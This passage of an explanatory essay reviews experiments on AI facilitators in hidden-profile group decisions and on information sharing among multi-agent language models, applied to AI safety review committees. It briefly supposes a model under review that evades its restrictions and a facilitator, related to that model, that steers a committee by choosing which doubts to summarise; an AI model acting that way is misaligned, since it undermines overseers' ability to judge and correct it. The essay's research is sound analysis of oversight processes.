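Neither experiment gave members of a group different facts, so neither shows that a premortem brings out unshared information. A premortem also produces stories, but the committee needs observations. After each story, the chair could ask whether anybody has seen something like it happen. If the story is about a model that evades its restrictions, Chloe might then describe the coding test.

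### Two experiments with AI facilitators

Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 professional facilitators in the United States and found that they typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. An AI system could attend every meeting for much less. Two large experiments have tested AI facilitators on hidden profiles, with mixed results.

Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and with a point for each good fact and a point off for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only about half of the facts, and Myloria looked best to all five. They typed in a shared chat for ten minutes, and the software stopped them from copying and pasting their information.

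The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. In others, an untrained sixth participant acted as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators got the same basic instructions, to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

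| Help | Groups | Every member added a new fact | Chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 71 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 61% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI addressed individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans, which may be why more people contributed. Some participants appreciated this, but one felt "a bit pressured". The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans, and participants found the AI more distracting.

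The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the AI's effect on correct decisions is between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 6.

The AI helped groups share more facts, but the extra facts apparently didn't change the balance of evidence much. If groups had decided just by counting the good and bad facts their members mentioned, 60% of those with no help and 63% of those with the AI would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups chose wrongly even though the facts they had mentioned favoured Eldoron. Their choices followed the evidence about Myloria, everyone's early favourite, more closely than the evidence about the other cities. This fits the earlier finding that people give less weight to facts that contradict their first preference.

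Córdova and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a faculty job. Candidate A was the best, with four "exceptional" ratings to three each for B and C. For each candidate, all members saw the same four of the ten ratings, and each member saw two more that the others could not see. One member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. The members discussed the candidates in a text chat for at least five minutes, then voted separately.

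A third of the groups had no AI facilitator. In another third, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The remaining groups had a shared one that wrote to everyone. Both facilitators used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. After each new message, the system rated from 0 to 100 how useful each of three actions would be: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate against an emerging consensus. It acted only if the highest score was above 70.

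| Help | Unshared facts about A mentioned, out of six | Groups that voted unanimously | Groups that voted unanimously for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 23 of 46 | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private AI facilitators | 1.9 | 37 of 46 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Shared AI facilitator | 2.3 | 38 of 46 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Correct decisions rose equally with shared and private facilitators, but only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of unshared facts that groups mentioned, so better sharing can't be the whole explanation. In 18 groups with no help, at least two members had seen enough by the end to work out that A was best. The same was true of only 13 groups with private facilitators, but those groups chose A far more often.

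The third column suggests another explanation. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. They don't report the number of unanimous groups, but it follows from their odds ratios. Among unanimous groups, 65% chose A with no help, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. The facilitators may therefore have mainly helped groups agree, with little effect on whether they agreed on the right answer.

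Unanimous mistakes also became slightly more common, rising from eight groups with no help to 11 with private facilitators and 12 with a shared facilitator. These numbers are small, so the difference may be chance. But a safety committee should be wary of a method that mainly produces agreement, because executives tend to trust a unanimous recommendation more than a divided one.

### Why the results might differ

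Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments. Combining the second experiment's two AI conditions gives a plausible gain of 7 to 41 percentage points, just above the range for the first experiment. But the experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Task | Choosing a city | Choosing a professor |
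| Starting preferences | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, one of them the best |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI wrote | Every 90 seconds, or when asked | When it judged that a message would help |
| What the AI did | Drew people out and listed pros and cons | Summarised, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate |
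| What counted as correct | A majority of members reported the best city as the group's choice | All three members voted for the best candidate |

The outcome measure could explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In the first, about 90% of all groups were already unanimous, which left a facilitator little room to increase agreement. In the second, half of the groups with no help were divided. A group that voted two to one for A counted as wrong there, but would have counted as correct under the first experiment's majority rule. Córdova and colleagues don't report how many groups split this way. If many did, the facilitators' advantage would shrink under majority rule.

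Starting preferences may matter as well. The groups choosing a professor always included someone whose own information favoured the right answer. Having such a member made a large difference when students chose pilots. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) also asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups in which each member preferred a different candidate chose correctly, but none of the groups whose members all started with the same preference did. A facilitator who keeps a discussion going may help a lone supporter of the right answer win the others over, but there is no such supporter when all five members prefer Myloria.

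GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and people may pay more attention to a message that arrives when they need it than to one that arrives on a timer. The devil's advocate messages may also have helped, since the first experiment had nothing like them. But the second experiment always offered all three kinds of message together, so it can't show what each contributed.

The two experiments also gave their AI facilitators different information about the members. In the second, the shared facilitator's instructions listed the subjects each member had private information about, such as funding or teaching, but not the ratings themselves. With that list, a facilitator can ask the right person about funding. The AI in the first experiment had no such list. A safety review committee wouldn't have one for the facts it most needs either, because nobody could tell the facilitator to ask Chloe about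 a coding test without already knowing that the test mattered.

Neither study can show which of these differences matters, because each tested its own facilitator on its own task. Researchers could find out by testing both facilitators on both tasks, with groups of three and five, and counting both majority and unanimous decisions each time. This would be fairly easy because Alsobay and colleagues have released their data and software, and both teams have published their AI's instructions.

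### When the group members are AI agents

A company might use a group of AI agents to help review a model. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether agents share what they know any better than people do. They built 65 hidden profiles and ran them on 15 AI models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% when several agents held different facts and discussed them.

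The researchers also gave three of the tasks to people. After discussion, people were right 38.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 agents 23.3%, although the agents had done better than people when they had every fact.

Telling the GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their score on these tasks to 46.7%. On a set of 18 tasks, Li and colleagues had the software add each agent's facts to its first message. Accuracy then rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had failed mainly because they didn't mention their facts, and they weighed those facts well once they had them. People, however, often stick with a wrong choice even after reading everything. A company that used AI agents to rehearse a committee procedure could therefore wrongly conclude that full disclosure would be enough for human reviewers.

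Assigned dissent had mixed effects. Telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A simple procedure worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This raised accuracy from 4–17% to 73–80% across the three models tested. A human committee could try this procedure in ten minutes, although nobody seems to have tested it with people.

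GPT-4.1 wrote most of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them. This may make the tasks unusually hard for GPT-4.1 and models like it. Companies have also released much stronger models since, so the 30.1% may be out of date. The problem was apparently still unsolved in August 2026, when *Consilience* (2026) described existing methods as only partial solutions and warned that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning.

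### From strangers to safety reviewers

The experiments with human groups are good evidence about cause and effect because the researchers assigned the help at random. Asking quiet people by name probably makes them contribute more, and any chair with a list of members can do it.

It is harder to say whether facilitators would help reviewers recognise what they should share. The participants had short lists of facts, all about a city or a candidate, whereas Chloe has months of memories and must first realise that a coding test matters for the release. A general request to share relevant information won't help if she thinks the test is irrelevant.

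The tasks also had correct answers that people could find by counting. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their kind of facilitator would help when there is no correct answer. Reviewers often have to compare very different kinds of evidence, such as a good test score and a colleague's unease.

Strangers online also have little reason to hide anything. In the second experiment, members earned an extra $1.50 each if they all chose the right candidate, so their interests were the same. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera compared groups whose members cooperated with groups whose members competed. Competing members held back more unshared information and were less willing to give up their first preference. A reviewer whose team has promised a launch date may behave more like the competing members, and a friendly prompt from a facilitator may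 not change that.

An AI company would probably use one of its own models as the facilitator, perhaps one closely related to the model under review, whereas the AI in these experiments had no connection to the cities or the candidates. A facilitator can influence a decision without recommending one by choosing which doubts to include in a summary, so members would need to check its summaries against what people said.

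The biggest gap in the evidence is how often a facilitator would cause false alarms by talking a committee out of a correct first impression, which neither experiment could have measured. In both experiments, most members started out favouring a wrong option, so anything that made groups reconsider had a good chance of helping. In real reviews, the first impression may usually be right. Suppose a committee's first impression is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and a facilitator corrects 24% of those mistakes but also talks the committee out of 5% (an invented figure) of its correct first impressions. The facilitator would fix 24 decisions and spoil 45. That could still be worthwhile if the 24 fixes prevented disasters and the 45 errors caused only short delays.
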